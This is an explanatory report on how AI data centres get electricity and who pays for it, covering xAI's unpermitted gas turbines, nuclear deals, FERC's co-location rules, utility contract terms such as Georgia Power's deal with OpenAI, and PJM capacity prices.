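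Google has not disclosed how much power the data centre will draw or when it will open, according to Power Magazine. Judging by the energy figures, the site will probably average well under a gigawatt. Even if the whole gigawatt were wind turbines running at 45 per cent of their rating, they would average 450 MW. If that were just over half of the site's power, the site would average less than 900 MW. The actual average should be lower still, because some of the gigawatt is solar, which yields less than wind, and some is batteries, which generate nothing.

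At Google and Intersect's earlier project in Haskell County, Texas, the power plant is being built before the data centre, the reverse of the usual order. Its 640 MW of solar panels and 1.3 GWh of batteries were due to start operating in June 2026, when work on the data centre had only recently begun. Intersect began as an ordinary solar developer, and its plants can presumably sell power to the Texas grid until the servers arrive. Google bought the company for $4.75 billion plus its debt, and with it several gigawatts of projects already in development. Few AI companies can afford to skip the early years of development by buying a developer.

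### The Colossus turbines and air permits

xAI showed in Memphis and neighbouring Southaven, Mississippi, how quickly gas turbines can replace a grid connection. Its turbines there also led to the main legal fight over whether such turbines need air permits.

The Clean Air Act generally requires a company to get a permit before building a large stationary source of pollution. The permit takes months to get and can require equipment that cleans the exhaust. Vehicles and many movable engines are covered by other rules, which mostly apply to the manufacturer. A power plant made of turbines on trailers could in principle come under either set of rules.

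xAI eventually had 35 turbines at its first Memphis site. According to TechSpot's *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center*, the company relied on a local rule that let generators run for up to 364 days without a permit. Shelby County gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, according to a news report cited in a letter on the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's website.

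xAI then built a larger plant in Southaven to power Colossus 2. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines needed no permit. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than twelve months. Between August and December xAI installed 27 of them, with at least 495 MW of capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. By May 2026 there were 46 temporary units, and the regulator told reporters that xAI didn't have to notify it when it added more, News From The States reported.

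A federal rule published in January 2026 added to the confusion. The civil rights organisation NAACP welcomed it because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote that it had always regulated turbines, "even those that may be portable", as stationary sources. In *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026), the law firm Clark Hill read the rule as good news for developers because it reduces the permit requirements for temporary turbines and for "mobile source turbines", a category the EPA had yet to define. Both readings can be right, because the EPA described its past practice in a way that hurt xAI's case but left itself room to treat trailer-mounted turbines more leniently in future.

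In March 2026 Mississippi's permit board voted unanimously to let xAI install the 41 permanent turbines. A state official said modelling showed their emissions would stay within federal and state limits, according to Mississippi Public Broadcasting. Residents complained of a constant hum from the temporary units. Civil rights and community groups appealed against the permit in April, and the NAACP separately sued xAI over the turbines it was already running without a permit.

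The Justice Department tried to have the NAACP's suit dismissed. On 19 October the court ruled that the Clean Air Act gives the government no right to end a citizens' lawsuit on its own, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, finding that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. The regulator had told xAI that it was, but the regulator's view did not bind the court.

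How much the plant pollutes is also in dispute. The NAACP said in its April complaint that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. By October Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, put the plant's potential at more than 5,000 tons. Growth to 46 turbines would bring the total to only about 2,900 tons if the added units were similar, so the higher figure presumably reflects larger or dirtier ones. Neither figure is a measurement of the plant's actual emissions.

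The lawsuit seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The maximum penalty for a year would be $45 million if the court counted the whole plant as one violation, or $1.2 billion if it counted each of the 27 turbines separately. Leaving half a gigawatt of servers idle for a year costs about $2 billion, so running the turbines might have been cheaper than waiting, even with the higher penalty. A company in this position would worry less about a fine than about a court order to shut the turbines down or to fit pollution controls before running them again.

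The suit is going ahead. The state has set dates for retiring the temporary turbines, some later than the original deadline. The permanent plant won't make Colossus 2 independent of the grid, because the permit covers 1.2 GW and the site could draw as much as 1.7 GW. The 1.7 GW figure is based on Epoch AI's estimate of 1,246 MW of IT power, plus cooling and losses.

### Nuclear power, now and in the 2030s

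A running reactor is the quickest source of large amounts of carbon-free power, but it usually already supplies other customers. Restarting a closed reactor adds to the total supply. Microsoft and Constellation committed $1.6 billion to reopening a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania by 2028, according to Power Magazine. Only a few closed reactors are in good enough condition to try restarting.

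New reactors are a much slower and less certain option. In October 2026 the utility American Electric Power (AEP) and the reactor developer X-energy agreed to study a 960 MW plant, made up of twelve 80 MW reactors, on AEP land near a retired coal plant in Sullivan County, Indiana. Amazon would release development money as the project reached agreed milestones, according to X-energy (2026). If one reactor stopped, the plant would lose a twelfth of its output, rather than all of it as a plant with a single large reactor would.

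The agreement covers only feasibility work. Radar Digital's *Amazon finances 960 MW nuclear project in Indiana* (2026) reports that the companies expect to decide by 2029 whether to build. X-energy has not yet finished a reactor of this design, and American regulators are still reviewing the construction permit for its first plant, at a Dow chemical site in Texas. If construction takes five years, the Indiana plant is unlikely to run before the mid-2030s, by which time servers bought today would have been scrapped.

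The Indiana plant would therefore give Amazon carbon-free power later in the life of its data centres, rather than help it get power sooner. The plant would feed the regional grid, so the data centres would still need grid connections. Amazon has a similar 960 MW project in Washington State that began as a 320 MW plan, according to Latitude Media.

World Nuclear News' *AEP, Amazon and X-energy planning 12-SMR plant* (2026) says that Amazon's purchase contract would cover the costs of the plant and its operation. If that includes overruns, Amazon would be taking on a risk that has caused heavy losses for utilities and their customers before. AEP's chief executive said the agreements would include all the financial safeguards the company considers essential for a nuclear project. But Amazon would buy the power only if the companies build the plant (Walton, 2026, *AEP signs 960-MW Indiana nuclear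 pact with Amazon, X-energy*), and it can still decide the price is too high.

### From the Talen refusal to PJM's new services

In 2024 the power company Talen Energy sold Amazon a data centre campus beside its Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for $650 million, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Amazon buys nuclear-powered data center from Talen*. The campus had room to grow to 960 MW, more than a third of the plant's output. The plant's connection agreement with PJM allowed 300 MW of co-located demand, and PJM asked FERC to approve an increase to 480 MW.

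Two utility groups, Exelon and AEP, objected that the data centre would benefit from the grid without paying for it, which they estimated could shift up to $140 million a year in costs to other customers. In November 2024 FERC refused the increase by two votes to one, because PJM had not shown why this plant needed terms that differed from its standard agreement. The decision stopped the expansion but did not settle what a co-located customer should pay.

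Talen and Amazon signed a new agreement in 2025. It covers the campus beside the plant and lets Talen deliver power to other Amazon sites in Pennsylvania, according to BIC Magazine. The power was to reach the campus over the local utility's wires, so Amazon would pay for delivery like other grid customers.

FERC opened an inquiry into PJM's rules and on 18 December 2025 found them unfair. PJM had no clear terms for co-location, so the utilities in its region treated similar projects differently, according to Troutman Energy Report. PJM also offered no service for data centres willing to limit what they took from the grid. FERC ordered PJM to offer three new services.

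Take a 1,000 MW data centre beside a reactor of the same size. Under ordinary firm service, it pays transmission charges on its full demand, and PJM plans to supply all of it if the reactor stops. The new services give it other choices:

- With firm contract demand, it might reserve 300 MW, enough to keep answering users' requests. If the reactor stops, the site has to cut its demand to 300 MW.
- With non-firm contract demand, it can draw up to a reserved amount when the grid has room. The service costs less, and PJM curtails it before firm customers.
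- Interim service is also non-firm, but it lasts only until the utility finishes the upgrades needed for ordinary firm service.

The order also limited netting, which means subtracting the demand met by a customer's own plant before calculating its transmission charges. PJM used to allow unlimited netting. Under the new rules, a customer can subtract at most 50 MW at one location, so a 1,000 MW site on ordinary service would pay for at least 950 MW. Customers who had a contract for on-site generation by 18 December 2025 can keep the old terms.

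In June 2026 FERC largely upheld its order and extended the new services to data centres with generation behind the meter, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). FERC also told PJM to let customers choose any amount of non-firm service, even 0 MW. A site that reserves nothing may not draw power from the grid, and every customer on the new services must install equipment that keeps it within its limit. PJM wanted to remove customers from the services after one failure to comply, but FERC set the threshold at two. A removed customer can still apply for ordinary firm service.

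Using more than the reserved amount costs twice the firm contract rate, with higher charges for repeated overuse. A customer on firm contract demand can't switch to the cheaper non-firm service for five years. This stops data centres from switching between the two services as market prices change after PJM has bought generating capacity for them.

PJM proposed to start the new services in June 2029, and FERC urged it to consider an earlier date. A plant owner who doesn't want to wait, or doesn't want a customer on PJM's system, can disconnect the plant from the grid and run it as an isolated supply. If the plant used to sell to the grid, the grid's other customers lose its output.

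### Do co-located customers pay for what they use?

Data centre developers say they should pay for the grid only to the extent that they use it, because a site that can keep its demand within its own plant's output doesn't need new lines. FERC accepted much of this argument because requiring every co-located site to buy full service could lead utilities to build unneeded upgrades.

Utilities reply that the site uses the grid all the time, even when it draws no power, because the grid keeps the plant's frequency steady and helps it restart after a blackout. FERC agreed that these services are worth paying for, and co-located customers will pay for both on their whole demand, including the part their own plant supplies. FERC declined to add a charge for sites that reserve 0 MW but still rely on the grid to stay synchronised, because the evidence did not justify one.

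Transmission costs are harder to assess. Suppose a region spends $1 billion a year on transmission and its customers have a combined peak of 10 GW, so they pay $100,000 per megawatt. If a new 1 GW data centre takes ordinary service and needs no upgrades, the cost is spread over 11 GW and the charge falls to about $91,000. If it co-locates with a power plant and reserves no transmission capacity, the charge stays at $100,000, so existing customers miss out on a saving but pay no more than before. Their bills rise only in a third case, where an existing 1 GW customer moves behind a power plant and the cost is spread over the remaining 9 GW, at about $111,000 per megawatt.

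The utilities' complaint about wires therefore seems weaker than they claim for a new site that stays within its limits, but they have a much better case if the site relies on the grid more than its reservation suggests.

Generating capacity is a larger concern. PJM is already short of it, and adding a gigawatt of demand without a gigawatt of supply makes the shortage worse, however the data centre is connected. If an existing reactor starts serving a data centre directly, other customers lose its output and someone has to replace that capacity. The region would be just as short if the reactor kept selling to the grid and the data centre bought its power there. A data centre that builds a new plant avoids adding to the shortage. FERC's December order made no findings on PJM's capacity market.

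FERC commissioner Judy Chang supported the June decision but worried that co-located sites taking little or no transmission service could leave other customers with the cost. She agreed to delay a separate "grid reliance" charge until PJM has experience with the new services, and said she was ready to act if costs shifted. PJM must report each year how much of each service customers take, what they pay and how often it curtails them. If the services start in 2029 as PJM proposed, the first full year of figures will not be available until 2030.

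## The supply contract and who pays for the new equipment

A data centre negotiating a supply contract with a utility wants power soon, terms that won't change, and freedom to leave, because nobody knows how much computing an AI company will need in ten years. The utility wants a guaranteed return on the substations, lines and perhaps power plants it has to build, which last for decades. If the data centre leaves and its payments don't cover what the utility spent, the utility's other customers, who took no part in the negotiation, may have to pay the rest.

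Some utilities negotiate each contract separately, and outsiders often can't see these contracts. Others have a large-load tariff, which sets standard published terms for very large customers.

### The terms, one by one

Contracted capacity is the most power the customer may draw. The utility builds for that amount, so a customer that is unsure how many chips it will get has a reason to ask for too much.

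The ramp-up schedule sets how much of the capacity the customer can use each year. A gigawatt customer might start with 250 MW and add the same amount every year for three years. With this schedule, the customer doesn't pay for a full gigawatt while most of its buildings are empty, and the utility knows when each transformer has to be ready.

The length of the contract largely determines how much of its spending the utility can recover from the customer. In a letter to Georgia's regulators, the environmental group NRDC (2026) and two other groups compared the terms of many tariffs. At least six tariffs require contracts of 15 years or more. The groups want at least 20 years, because utilities often spread the cost of their equipment over 30 years or longer. Even 15 years is a long time for an AI company, since it spans about three generations of servers.

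The minimum bill is what the customer owes even if it uses less power than it contracted for. Utilities usually charge large customers separately for energy and for peak demand, and the minimum mostly applies to the demand charge. NRDC found minimums of 75 to 100 per cent of contracted or scheduled demand. With an 85 per cent minimum, a customer that contracts for 1,000 MW and never draws more than 600 MW still pays for 850 MW, so it is expensive to request too much capacity.

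Collateral is money or a guarantee that the utility can claim if the customer stops paying. It matters because the company that signs may be a subsidiary with few assets. Dominion in Virginia asks for $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a gigawatt, and returns a fourteenth of it each year. A customer with excellent credit can get up to 70 per cent off, which reduces the collateral for a gigawatt to as little as $450 million. Consumers Energy in Michigan asks by default for half of the minimum charges left in the contract. NRDC prefers cash or a bank's irrevocable letter of credit to a parent company's guarantee, because complicated financing can make it unclear who is backing the project. It points out that in Louisiana, Meta won approval for three new gas plants and on the same day sold 80 per cent of its ownership of a data centre, in a deal that lets it leave after as little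 as four years.

Deciding who pays is simplest for equipment that only the data centre uses, such as its own substation. The data centre can pay for this equipment in advance, which removes the risk that other customers will have to. But a utility generally earns no return on equipment a customer has paid for, so it may prefer to invest its own money and charge the data centre over time. The costs of shared lines and power plants are harder to assign, because other customers will also use them.

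A customer that ends the contract early pays an exit fee. The fee commonly equals the minimum charges for the remaining years, though some utilities accept less. Wisconsin Electric proposed charging the remaining value of any equipment dedicated to the customer. Contracts also have to cover a customer that stays but needs less power. Appalachian Power allows a 20 per cent reduction without penalty in the eighth year, with 42 months' notice, while the Rappahannock cooperative in Virginia allows none.

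The interruption clause also affects the cost, because the utility may need to build fewer plants if the customer accepts cuts in supply at peak times.

### A $2 billion plant and a 15-year contract

Suppose a utility builds a $2 billion power plant for one data centre and recovers the cost evenly over 40 years, or $50 million a year. A 15-year contract brings in $750 million, which leaves $1.25 billion unrecovered when the contract ends. The table shows how other terms would change that amount. It leaves out fuel, interest and the utility's profit, and its examples use a minimum bill of 80 per cent of the full charge, or $40 million a year.

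| What happens | Customer pays | Left unrecovered |
|---|---|---|
| Customer stays 15 years and uses everything it contracted for | $750 million | $1,250 million |
| Stays 15 years but uses half, with no minimum bill | $375 million | $1,625 million |
| Stays 15 years but uses half, with the minimum bill | $600 million | $1,400 million |
| Leaves after 5 years, with no exit fee | $250 million | $1,750 million |
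| Leaves after 5 years and pays 3 years' minimum bills | $370 million | $1,630 million |
| Leaves after 5 years and pays all 10 remaining years' minimum bills | $650 million | $1,350 million |
| Leaves after 5 years and pays the plant's whole unrecovered cost | $2,000 million | Nothing |
| Stays 15 years, with the cost recovered over 15 years instead of 40 | $2,000 million | Nothing |

A minimum bill and an ordinary exit fee protect the utility's income during the contract, but they don't reduce the $1.25 billion still unrecovered when it ends. Only a longer contract, faster recovery or a much larger exit fee would reduce that amount.

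Faster recovery costs the customer less than one might expect. At $2,500 per kilowatt, an 800 MW gas plant costs $2 billion. If the utility earns 8 per cent a year on whatever it has not yet recovered, the first year's charge is $210 million with 40-year recovery and $293 million with 15-year recovery. For a data centre that uses 75 per cent of the plant's capacity on average, the difference is about $16 per MWh, and it shrinks every year because the customer is paying off the balance faster. A developer that could afford an extra $120 per MWh for five years to get power a year sooner should be able to afford that too. But it might fairly complain that after 15 years the utility's other customers would get a paid-off plant with 25 years of life left.

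The $1.25 billion is also lost only if no other customer needs the plant. In a growing region another customer probably will, and by then the plant may be cheap compared with a new one. The worst case is a collapse in AI spending, because many data centres would leave at once and the utility would need new customers just when it had the most spare capacity. Regulators would then have to decide how to divide the loss between the remaining customers and the utility's shareholders.

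### Georgia Power's contract with OpenAI

The largest contract to test these protections is for a campus that OpenAI plans in Effingham County, near Savannah. Georgia Power (2026) announced in July that it would supply about 3,200 MW under what it calls a 25-year agreement. OpenAI would pay the full cost of the infrastructure and reduce its demand by up to 1,000 MW when the grid is strained. Delivery is planned in phases from 2028 to 2032, according to The Current GA's *State regulator reviews OpenAI, Georgia Power contract* (2026). The campus's published price is $20 billion, but 3.2 GW at $30 billion per gigawatt would cost $96 billion, so the published price probably covers a first phase or leaves out the servers.

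The flexible gigawatt could be worth a lot to other customers. Supplying it firmly with gas would take about 1.3 GW of plant at PJM's 78 per cent rating and cost around $3.2 billion. The saving depends on how often and how quickly Georgia Power can call for cuts, and those terms are secret. Lutz (2026) reports in *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW* that the clause allowing these cuts is the first of its kind that Georgia Power's parent company has written into a data centre contract.

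Georgia had prepared for customers like this one. In January 2025 the Georgia Public Service Commission (2025) approved special rules for new customers above 100 MW. These customers may have to pay for the power plants and lines that supply them, as well as the equipment at their site, and Georgia Power can sign them to contracts of 15 years instead of five. Under the *Order on Georgia Power Company's Revision to Rules and Regulations* (2025), the customer pays the ordinary rate or its minimum bill each month, whichever is higher. If it leaves early, it owes the minimum bill for every remaining month. The commission can raise the ordinary rate later, but not the minimum bill, so it is important to set the minimum correctly at the start. When the commission issued the order, its staff had seen Georgia Power's method for setting the minimum but no calculation they could reproduce.

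Under the same rules, the staff have 30 days to review each contract, and if they don't object, it takes effect without a vote of the commissioners. Georgia Power filed OpenAI's contract on 15 July 2026. A day before the deadline, with the staff ready to object, the company agreed to treat the contract as filed on 27 July, which moved the deadline to 26 August (The Current GA, 2026). Georgia Power and the staff filed a joint statement about an hour before the new deadline. The next day the company filed the signed contract, for 3,210 MW, as a trade secret "in its entirety" (Haswell, 2026, *Executed Large Load Contract Filing*).

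The joint statement by the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026) staff and Georgia Power is the best public evidence of how the deal protects other customers. Georgia Power promises that if a data centre ends its contract early, it won't ask customers below 100 MW to make up the lost revenue. It will also tell the commission within 15 days of a customer giving notice, publish a summary of each new contract, and report on its data centre customers twice a year.

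### How far the promise goes

The promise covers only the years that were left in the cancelled contract. In the $2 billion example, it would cover payments missed between years five and fifteen, but not the $1.25 billion that remains afterwards. John Wilson, an expert witness for NRDC and its allies, warned in 2025 that if contracts are too short to pay off the plants, future customers may have to pay the rest.

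Georgia Power will also measure any shortfall against the costs it forecast when it set the minimum bills, so the shortfall won't include overruns if a new plant costs more than forecast. This is a serious omission because the Vogtle reactors, which the company built, ran far over budget.

The shortfall is also a total for all the data centres. Suppose one leaves and, after its exit payment, $500 million of forecast costs remain uncovered, while the others pay $400 million more than it costs to serve them. The shortfall is then only $100 million. Homes and small businesses won't pay the missing $500 million directly, but they may lose the benefit of the $400 million, which could have lowered their rates. The commission decides whether Georgia Power may recover any remaining shortfall and from whom, possibly from other large customers. Georgia Power has promised not to ask small customers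 for the money, but the statement doesn't rule out the commission charging them.

Georgia Power also promised that revenue from large customers would put "downward pressure" of at least $15 a month, or $180 a year, on a typical household's bill, up from the minimum of $8.50 a month it had already agreed to for 2029 to 2031. Kann and Swartz (2026), in *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved*, explain that this means base rates $15 lower than they would otherwise have been. Bills could still rise because of fuel costs or storm damage (The Current GA, *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI*, 2026).

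Nobody can observe what rates would otherwise have been, but there is a mechanism for keeping the promise. When the commission sets rates, it forecasts how much large customers will pay, and the other customers cover the rest. Georgia Power has agreed to a minimum for that forecast. If the data centres then pay less, the utility, rather than its small customers, should bear the shortfall until the next rate case. Georgia Power expects $950 million a year in added revenue from its large-load contracts, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*. It has 2.8 million customers of all kinds, so $180 for each household would take at most about half of that revenue.

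The $15 also depends on the commission approving enough contracts to use the generating capacity it authorised in December 2025. That capacity was about 9,900 MW, according to Georgia Power's *Georgia PSC approves plan to deliver savings for electric customers* (2025), and OpenAI's contract covers about a third of it. The condition looks achievable, since Georgia Power (2026) listed 12,400 MW of commitments from 31 large projects in its report for the first quarter of 2026. But it gives regulators a reason to keep approving data centres, because refusing them could deprive households of the larger discount.

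Critics welcomed the agreement but were not satisfied. Liz Coyle of the consumer group Georgia Watch told Kann and Swartz that the letter was "full of 'ifs'" that could let costs reach other customers later. In *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract* (2026), the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy called the agreement a step forward but "not enough", and objected that the commissioners had never voted. Commissioner Alicia Johnson, whose district includes the site, had wanted more scrutiny but eventually supported the deal.

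Before the approval, Commissioner Peter Hubbard said loopholes let a data centre pay for only four years instead of 15, The Current GA reported. His claim conflicts with the 2025 order, under which a departing customer owes its minimum bill for the whole remaining term. But the order describes draft terms, and a signed contract may differ. Publishing OpenAI's exit terms would resolve this without revealing anything about its chips or plans.

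### AEP Ohio and the Tennessee Valley Authority

In Ohio, the terms are public. The state's utility commission ordered AEP Ohio to create a tariff for data centres after the utility, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others reached a settlement (PUCO, 2025). The law firm Vorys summarises the main terms, which differ from Georgia's in several ways.

| Term | AEP Ohio | Georgia Power |
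|---|---|---|
| Length | Ramp-up of at most 4 years, then at least 8 years | Up to 15 years under the 2025 rules |
| Minimum bill | Up to 85% of contracted capacity, against 65% before | An amount set for each customer to recover the costs of serving it |
| Leaving early | All remaining minimum charges, or in some cases 3 years' worth | All remaining minimum bills |
| Collateral | Required unless the customer has strong credit ratings and ample cash | Set in each contract |
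| Public access | Published tariff | Secret contract with a public summary |

The three-year exit fee is the weakest part of the Ohio terms. A customer that qualified for this option with seven years left on its contract could leave without paying for four of them. Georgia's rule is stricter as written, but Ohio's customers can see which rule applies to them.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association opposed the tariff. An expert witness for the group said it could create "several billion dollars in new costs to customers", and the group later pointed out that AEP had told investors the minimum charges were raising its revenue (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More*, 2025). The increase in revenue proves little, since a minimum bill is supposed to bring in revenue when customers use less than they reserved. EPRI (2025) reports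 that the commission treated data centres differently because they carry risks common to their whole industry. This reasoning fits the worst case in the plant example, in which all the data centres leave at once.

The Ohio tariff protects customers from a narrower risk than Georgia's rules do. AEP Ohio delivers electricity but doesn't own the power plants, so the minimum charges mostly pay for wires. Ohio customers pay for generating capacity through PJM's market, which a local tariff can't control.

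The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) owns power plants and has begun using its own large-load tariff. DiGangi (2026), in *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*, reported the deal in November, along with TVA's plan for a 1.5 GW gas plant by 2032. At $2,500 per kilowatt, that plant would cost about $3.8 billion. TVA has no shareholders, so if a data centre leaves and its collateral and exit fee don't cover the cost, TVA has to recover the rest from its other customers. Georgia's commission, by contrast, could refuse to let Georgia Power recover part of such a loss from customers, so the company's investors would bear that part. TVA therefore needs stronger contract terms than an investor-owned utility to give households the same protection.

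### Can a data centre lower other people's bills?

A new data centre can lower other customers' bills if it pays more than it adds to the cost of the system. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, so a new customer who needs no upgrades lowers everyone else's share of that cost, as in the earlier transmission example.

The result changes if the utility has to build expensive new plants and adds their cost to a common pool. Suppose its existing 10 GW of plants have $10 billion left to pay off, or $1,000 per kilowatt, and it builds 3 GW for data centres at $2,500 per kilowatt. The pool grows to $17.5 billion for 13 GW, or about $1,350 per kilowatt. The data centres would pay about $4 billion of the $7.5 billion cost of their plants, and existing customers would pay the other $3.5 billion.

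NRDC fears something similar in Georgia, where the usual method of dividing costs could assign about half the cost of new plants to households. A minimum bill based on the cost of the new plants is meant to prevent this, so critics want to see how Georgia Power calculates that minimum.

*The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026), a national modelling study by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares two futures in which data centres use 12 or 18 per cent of American power generation in 2035. In the higher-demand case, the total cost of running the system is 13 to 15 per cent higher, but that cost is spread over more electricity sales, so the average rate hardly changes. Commercial rates fall by about 3 per cent, while residential rates rise by about 2 per cent, or $3 on a monthly bill of $150.

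The commercial result may make the effect on ordinary businesses look better than it is. Data centres count as commercial customers, and very large customers usually pay less per unit, so the average commercial rate can fall even if a bakery's doesn't. The small residential increase reflects only the difference between two levels of growth, not the whole effect of data centres. Carter and colleagues also assumed that developers would not pay extra to protect other customers, so contracts like Georgia's could improve the result for households if they work.

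### PJM's capacity auctions

The strongest evidence that data centres raise other people's bills comes from PJM. In its capacity auctions, PJM buys promises from power plants to be available in a future year, and it pays the same price for nearly all of that capacity. Utilities and other suppliers are charged for the capacity and pass the cost on to customers.

*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a report from New Jersey's utility regulator, gives the results of the last five main auctions:

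| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt-day |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 |

Temporary price caps kept the last three from going higher. A fairly small addition to demand can have this effect because it changes the price of all the capacity, old and new. Suppose customers need 100 GW and the price is $100 per megawatt-day, which costs them $3.65 billion a year. Data centres then add 5 GW when supply is tight, and the price doubles to $200. The data centres pay the full price for their own share, $365 million a year, but the other customers' cost for the same 100 GW also doubles, to $7.3 billion.

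PJM's independent market monitor estimates how much data centre demand adds to the cost of each auction by comparing the actual total with what it would have been without that demand. In the latest auction, data centres accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total, or 38 per cent, the monitor told the trade publication Utility Dive. Over the last four auctions, they accounted for $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46 per cent.

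Data centres pay some of that money. The 10 GW or so of large computing sites already in PJM would pay around $1.2 billion a year at $325 per megawatt-day. Even 30 GW would pay only $3.6 billion, so other customers probably pay a large part of the $6.3 billion.

In the auction for 2027/28, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion in costs to data centres, and about $6.2 billion of that was for sites still to be built, Utility Dive reported. If some of those sites never open, customers will have paid higher prices because of a bad forecast.

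From January to July 2026, data centres added $10.48 per MWh through the capacity market, or 9 per cent of PJM's wholesale price, according to Utility Dive (2026). For a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, that would be about $10 a month if suppliers passed it on evenly. The estimate leaves out any effect on energy prices and transmission charges.

The monitor's comparison shows how much cheaper the auctions would have been with the same power plants and less demand. It doesn't prove that data centres are the only cause of high prices. Without the expected growth, owners might have closed more old plants, making prices higher than the comparison suggests. Supply has also been slow to respond. PJM's *2027/2028 Shortfall Paper* (2026) attributes the shortage to supply-chain problems as well as data centres, and New Jersey's regulator found that uncertainty about future demand and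 PJM's rules was discouraging investors.

### Why both findings can be right

Georgia Power owns most of the plants that serve its customers and charges for them based on their cost. Building an expensive new plant for OpenAI doesn't raise what customers pay for the old ones, so a contract that makes OpenAI pay for the new plant can protect everyone else. In PJM, new demand also raises what customers pay for the old plants. A contract between a data centre and its utility can cover the cost of every wire and substation without preventing that increase.

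New customers lower average costs when the grid has spare capacity or once suppliers have had time to build more. Rhodium's flat average rate is for 2035. Through 2030, suppliers in the same model add very little capacity in response to higher demand and instead run existing coal and gas plants harder. PJM is in that earlier period now. It has too little supply, and most of the revenue from its high prices goes to owners of existing plants.

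The claim that data centres raise other customers' bills is well supported for PJM in these years, but it isn't a general rule. Those bills could fall where a utility has spare capacity or a well-written contract. However, PJM's customers are already paying more, while the Georgia discount has only been promised.

PJM's planned purchase of extra supply is meant to charge the cost of new plants to the customers who caused it. The political statement behind the purchase called for 15-year contracts and for PJM to charge utilities with data centres first, according to Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure*. The statement also extended the price cap for two more auctions. The cap saves customers money now, but it gives investors less reason to build the plants that would bring prices down.

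### The White House pledge

The Trump administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, from March 2026, applies the same principle to the whole country. Under it, data centre developers would pay for the new power supply and grid upgrades their sites need. *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026) reports that in July the White House expanded the pledge and Congress moved to write such protections into law, with support from both parties.

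A company that keeps the pledge could solve most of the PJM problem, provided its new power plant starts running when its data centre does. The plant would add as much supply as the data centre adds demand, so the auction price need not rise. If the data centre opens in 2028 and the plant in 2032, other customers face four years of higher prices even though the company has paid for everything it promised. To protect them during those years, the pledge would have to require the company to delay the data centre, accept interruptions to its power or compensate them.

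Carter and colleagues point to another cost that the pledge can't remove. Data centres compete with everyone else for transformers, turbines and construction crews, which makes these more expensive even for a utility replacing an old substation in a town with no data centre.

Enforcement would also be difficult without legislation. States control retail rates, so the White House can't order a utility to charge a data centre more, and a company's promise to pay "its share" means little until a regulator decides what that share is. Congress could change the law, but it would have to settle the same dispute over state and federal powers that has slowed FERC. Even then, regulators would need to know which plants a utility had built for which customers. Howland reports that this is one reason the Energy Department wants PJM to track each project, so that PJM could assign the cost of new power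 plants to the data centres that prompted them, including data centres that shrank or were never built.

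## Utility boards and commissions that approve the deals

In the United States three kinds of public body approve the rates, contracts and power plants behind a large data centre.

| | City or cooperative board | TVA's board | State commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | A mayor or council, or the cooperative's own customers | The president, with the Senate's consent | The governor in most states, voters in about ten |
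| What it can refuse | Its own utility's contracts, rates and spending | Very large loads, rates and new plants across TVA's region | Rates, plants and some contracts that a separate company proposes |
| What evidence it sees | Mostly its own staff's | Mostly its own staff's | Sworn evidence from the utility, the commission's staff and opponents |
| Who can challenge it | Residents or members, by voting or suing | Mainly people suing under environmental law, since courts rarely review TVA's rates | Any party to the case, in the state courts |

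City utility boards and TVA's board run the utilities whose contracts they judge. They can set terms directly, but they usually hear only one side in detail. A state commission works more like a court. The utility has to prove its case, and opponents can demand documents and question witnesses.

None of the three can easily turn a customer away, because utilities generally have a duty to serve anyone in their territory who meets their terms. All three have more power over those terms, the timing and the new equipment.

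### Memphis and the TVA board

xAI wanted 150 MW for its first Colossus data centre, in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), owns the local wires and could arrange a new substation, for which xAI paid. But MLGW buys its power from TVA, whose policy requires its board to approve any load above 100 MW, according to Memphis Flyer. MLGW could have supplied 100 MW on its own authority, but not 150.

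TVA's board unanimously approved supplying power to xAI on 7 November 2024, according to West Kentucky Star's *TVA board meets in Murray*. Before the vote, several members asked how xAI had affected the nearby neighbourhoods of Westwood and Boxtown, Hardiman (2024) reports in *TVA board votes to serve xAI, but not without questions*.

Jeff Lyash, then TVA's chief executive, said TVA could not deny MLGW's request. "Our answer will always be yes," he told reporters, but he said TVA could decide when and under what conditions to grant the request (LPM, 2024). One condition was that xAI reduce its demand when the grid was under strain. Hardiman reported in *TVA board to vote on powering xAI* that, according to a person familiar with xAI's thinking, the company planned to go further and cut its load to zero if necessary. MLGW had its own conditions on energy storage, recycled water and community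 benefits. TVA officials said xAI had met or exceeded them.

Local groups had wanted the TVA board to refuse the deal, or at least set stricter terms. In a statement published by the Southern Environmental Law Center (2024), LaTricea Adams of Young, Gifted & Green said TVA should hold xAI accountable for the health of people living nearby. But Colossus was already running on temporary gas turbines when the board met. This weakened the board's bargaining position, because a refusal might have left the neighbours with more turbine exhaust.

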